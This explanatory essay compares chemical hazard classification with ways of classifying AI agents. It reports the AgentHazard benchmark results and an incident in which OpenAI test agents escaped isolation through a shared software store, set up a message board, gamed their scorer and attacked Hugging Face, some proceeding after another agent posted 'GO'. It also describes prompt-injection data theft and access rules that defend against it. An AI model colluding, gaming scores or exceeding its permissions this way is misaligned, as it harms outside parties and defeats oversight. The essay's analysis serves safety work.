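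Repetition therefore helps toxicologists more than it helps people testing AI agents. If the errors in separate LD50 studies are independent, averaging four studies halves the margin of uncertainty on the logarithmic scale. Running the blackmail scenario 10,000 times would give a very precise rate for that scenario, but a firm would still have to guess how the agent would behave in its own office.

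Toxicologists can also correct for the difference between rats and people by studying how each species breaks down a chemical, or they can use good human data instead. For agents, records of real use could serve the same purpose as human data, and developers already collect them. But while a poisoning from 1950 is still good evidence about arsenic, an agent's records from last year may be out of date if it has a new tool or a new version has been released.

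A firm can get some of this evidence itself by hiding tests in the agent's ordinary work. It could mix three false invoices a month with the 200 real ones, payable to one of its own bank accounts so that a mistake costs nothing. If the invoices were realistic enough, there would be little to show the agent that it was being tested.

After a year, the firm would have 36 results. An agent that pays one false invoice in ten would have about a 98% chance of paying at least one of them. An agent that pays one in 1,000 would have about a 96% chance of paying none.

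## Whether safe parts make a safe whole

Even if the office agent passed every hidden test, the result would apply only to that agent with that set of tools. The firm might then connect it to a calendar or to a supplier's agent. A chemist with an untested mixture can use the mixture formula to estimate its toxicity from the known toxicities of its ingredients.

A similar formula for agents would need a score for each part (a model, a tool, a permission, a step) that stayed the same whatever the part was combined with. It would also need a rule for combining the scores, with known exceptions, as the chemical formula has for reactions and synergies. None of the schemes described so far has such a formula, and recent experiments suggest that one would be hard to write.

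### Steps that look harmless

Suppose the manager asks the office agent to send the supplier list to the firm's accountant. The agent exports the list and puts it in a shared folder. The accountant can't open the folder, so the agent opens it to anyone with the link. Each step is an ordinary office task, but together the steps put every supplier's bank details on the open web.

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice that a series of routine-looking steps is leading to harm, and stop. Each of its 2,653 cases combines such steps with a harmful goal, such as stealing data or destroying files. The researchers ran the cases in isolated environments, and an AI judge read the record of each run to decide whether the agent had done the harm.

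They used three software frameworks, Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow, which connect a model to its tools and keep track of its work. The models were mostly open ones from the Qwen, Kimi and GLM families. Claude Code is Anthropic's product, but they used no Claude models.

In the main results, agents did the harm in 20.4% to 82.9% of cases, depending on the model and the framework. The fuller results in the appendix go up to 90.0%. These are the figures for five of the models:

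| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | IFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20.4% | 24.1% | 80.5% |
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6% | 71.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 57.8% | 64.1% | 74.7% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 78.3% | 50.0% | 84.2% |
| GLM-4.6 | 82.9% | 70.8% | 89.0% |

Kimi-K2 did harm about a third as often as Kimi-K2.5 in Claude Code, but more often in the other two frameworks. Fixed danger scores for the two models can't produce both results, because the model with the higher score would do more harm in every framework. This is true whether the formula adds the scores, multiplies them or combines them in some other way, as long as a higher score means more harm.

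The differences are too large to be chance, but they may reflect how well a model uses each framework's tools. A model that handles Claude Code's tools badly might fail to finish the harmful task, and the success rate doesn't separate such failures from refusals. Whatever the cause, a label based on tests in one framework would mislead a customer who used another.

For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the judge also assessed the runs step by step. It found harm after the first step in 23% to 34% of cases, depending on the framework, and after the third step in 45% to 68%. Much of the harm therefore appeared only as the steps accumulated. But the cases that the judge rated harmful after the first step are poor examples of safe parts making an unsafe whole.

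The researchers also tried safety filters that read only the task descriptions. The best filter flagged 4% of the first steps, and 27% of the cases when it read all the steps together. Checking the whole sequence helps, but only if the checker can identify what the steps will result in.

Feng, Ding and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent could complete them only by causing the harm. The percentages therefore don't show how often agents cause harm in ordinary office work. The models tested were also much weaker than the strongest ones of December 2026, which may do better.

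### The Hugging Face break-in

In AgentHazard, the researchers planned the harmful sequence, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents put one together themselves when they broke into Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a test of hacking ability that went badly wrong.

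Each agent had to break into a particular program through a particular flaw. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they could install ordinary software from a shared internal store. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents stuck on those tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score, and noticed traces of other agents in the store. One of them began leaving messages there. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had used the store as a message board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

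The agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a public description of the test and believed that the scorer would also check how they got their answers. They hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so these efforts did not raise the agents' score, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) points out.

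Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that its members could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that others could learn from. A capability score for a single agent would not have shown this.

The messages also affected what agents would do. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO", which it took as authorization. Some agents refused and left, but of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in.

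Some of the parts were already unsafe. The software store had security flaws that nobody knew about, and some Hugging Face users had left their credentials exposed on the internet. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, and OpenAI later found that the model's attempts to probe forbidden parts of its environment had become more common during training.

The message board is a better example of safe parts combining badly. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had set up an earlier board in May using credentials the company had given them for installing software. They didn't need to exploit any flaw. An inspector looking at one agent would have seen permission to use a software store, which would have raised little concern.

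### What would have raised the alarm

The main ways of classifying agents would have given different warnings about this test:

| Basis | Would it have flagged the test? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Perhaps too late | OpenAI was running the test to measure capability |
| Propensity | Yes, if somebody had measured it | Forbidden probing increased during training |
| Use | No | Testing hacking ability is not a use on the EU's high-risk list |
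| Autonomy | Yes, along with many harmless tests | The agents worked for long periods without supervision |
| Access granted | Probably not | The agents officially had a sandbox and a software store |
| Whole system | Possibly | An analyst might have asked what agents could do through a shared store |

A capability class could still have helped if OpenAI had based it on earlier results and used it to decide how closely to watch the agents. The company now does this by requiring monitoring of models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part in the attack. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

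Propensity is harder to use because it depended heavily on the set-up. In a test that OpenAI designed afterwards, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. A class based on the bare model would greatly overstate the danger of the product, while a class based on the product would have understated the danger in the July test.

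Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warnings that didn't depend on any classification. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board. In June, a security alert led staff to another board, but they advised that the test could continue. In early July, OpenAI took the compromised store offline and later rebuilt it, which wiped the board. It resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents were running a new board the next day.

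One case is enough to show that agents can form a group when their developer believes they are isolated. A safety argument that classifies agents one at a time therefore has to establish that they are separate. The case doesn't show how often such groups form, especially since OpenAI had turned off many of its usual safeguards and some agents had far more computing time for reasoning than its customers can buy.

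Wijk and colleagues were not asked to determine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. They also had about 1,300 very long transcripts to cover and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. But they mention similar message boards in incidents involving other companies' agents, so the July incident was probably not a complete anomaly.

### A self-driving laboratory

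Self-driving laboratories involve both chemical hazard classes and AI agents. In such a laboratory, an AI system chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the system uses the results to choose the next one.

Suppose every bottle in an automated lab has the correct hazard label, the AI planner never combines incompatible ingredients in an experiment, and the robot has passed its safety inspection. The robot runs one experiment on Monday and another on Tuesday, and empties the leftovers from both into the same waste container, where they react. Both experiments were safe and the robot did what it was told, but the planner had checked the ingredients only within each experiment and had no record of what was in the waste.

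A chemist could have learned from the hazard information that the two liquids must not meet, but somebody had to look at the schedule and the plumbing to find out that they would. STPA's diagrams are meant to reveal this kind of gap. A second waste container would keep the liquids apart.

People cause accidents like this in ordinary laboratories too. A well-designed planner might prevent more of them than it causes, since it can check the waste before every step. But if the laboratory's purpose is to make new substances, some of its products will have no hazard class until somebody assigns one, and a fast enough laboratory could make them faster than people can classify them.

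### The chemists' answer

The best objection is that chemists have always faced the problem of safe parts making an unsafe whole, and have coped with it. Bleach and acidic toilet cleaner are sold in the same supermarket aisle, but they release chlorine gas when mixed. The formula that classifies a mixture by its ingredients doesn't predict this reaction, so chemists keep lists of substances that must be kept apart.

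The international rules for carrying dangerous goods by sea contain such a list, a table with the hazard classes along both sides. Each cell shows whether two classes must be kept apart, and how far. The nine main classes make only 36 pairs, and even with the subdivisions the table fits on a page. If a list can make up for the limits of the mixture formula, perhaps one could do the same for agents.

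This is a good objection, and it means the lack of a formula doesn't settle the matter. But the table for ships works because two substances react the same way on every ship, and because drums stay where the crew puts them.

Order and content also matter much more for agents. Suppose the office agent has five kinds of action: reading a message, looking up a record, changing a record, sending a message and making a payment. These make 10 pairs, but 5^10, or almost 10 million, sequences of ten steps. Banning pairs would also be too crude, because the agent has to look up a record and then send a message to answer a supplier's question, and it would use the same two actions to leak the ledger.

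### Rules against combining access

It is possible to list dangerous combinations of access, though not every dangerous sequence. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) warns against giving an agent three things at once: private data, content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection because a language model can't reliably distinguish its owner's instructions from a stranger's. An attacker can therefore email the agent and ask it to forward the firm's secrets. This theft works only if the agent has access to the secrets, reads messages from outsiders, and can send data out, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it.

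Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta would let an agent have at most two of these properties in a single session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes things or communicates externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three must not work autonomously. A person must approve its actions, or the firm must have another reliable check. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the addition of "changing things" because the trifecta covers only data theft. Meta's rule also covers an attacker who tricks an agent into deleting a file or making a payment.

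Both rules resemble the table for ships. Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers, and only one requires supervision. An inspector could answer the questions without testing the model, so it doesn't matter whether the model would recognize a test.

The office agent has all three properties. It reads mail from strangers, it can see the ledger, and it makes payments. The firm could remove any one of them:

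| Property removed | What the firm would change | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | The agent reads mail only from known suppliers | A criminal may take over a supplier's mailbox |
| Private data | The agent loses access to the ledger and the firm's other records | It can't match invoices to orders |
| Changing things | The agent prepares payments and emails, and the manager approves them | The manager may approve them unread |

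The last option is the most practical, but it depends on the manager paying attention. Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* discusses an Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checker, called auto mode, would have blocked 89% of those commands but still let through about one in nine.

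### How far the rules reach

Better models may eventually make such rules unnecessary. In tests Anthropic commissioned in summer 2026, none of 720 prompt injection attacks succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. Willison would love to believe the problem is solved for that product, but he wants more independent confirmation.

In 2025, researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which were originally reported to stop almost all attacks. By adapting their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Even if the 720 attacks were independent and typical of real ones, the true success rate could plausibly be 0.4%. At that rate, a criminal who emailed 1,000 firms could expect to trick about four agents.

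OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT users in June 2026, is closer to the rules. It limits outgoing network requests without relying on an AI's judgement. The model may still read an attacker's instructions, but it has fewer ways to send data out.

The rules against combining access are easy to check and useful against theft and sabotage by outsiders, but they help much less with an agent's own mistakes. When the office agent removes duplicates from the supplier register, it works only with the firm's own records, so it has two of the three properties and complies with Meta's rule. It can still delete the entry for a branch that the firm needs to pay. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule also does not depend on the agent's payment limit.

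Like permission scores, Meta's rule depends on the agent not gaining more access. One of Meta's examples of an agent without sensitive access is an agent in a test environment, which is where OpenAI's agents started. But Meta designed the rule for attacks by outsiders, so the break-in is a poor test of it.

Meta's rule can also fail when a firm applies it to each agent separately. Suppose one agent reads the mail, another reads the ledger and a third makes payments. Each has only one of the three properties, so each complies. But if they can write freely to one another, the group has all three properties, and a criminal's instructions could pass from the first agent to the third.

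The firm could apply the rule to the whole group, which would then need supervision. It could also limit what passes between the agents. The agent that reads the mail might fill in a form with only a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount, leaving no room for a criminal's instructions. Ordinary software could check these entries against the order before the third agent paid.

Both solutions require the firm to know which agents can reach one another. A diagram based on the design of OpenAI's test would have shown a line from each agent to the software store and no lines between agents.
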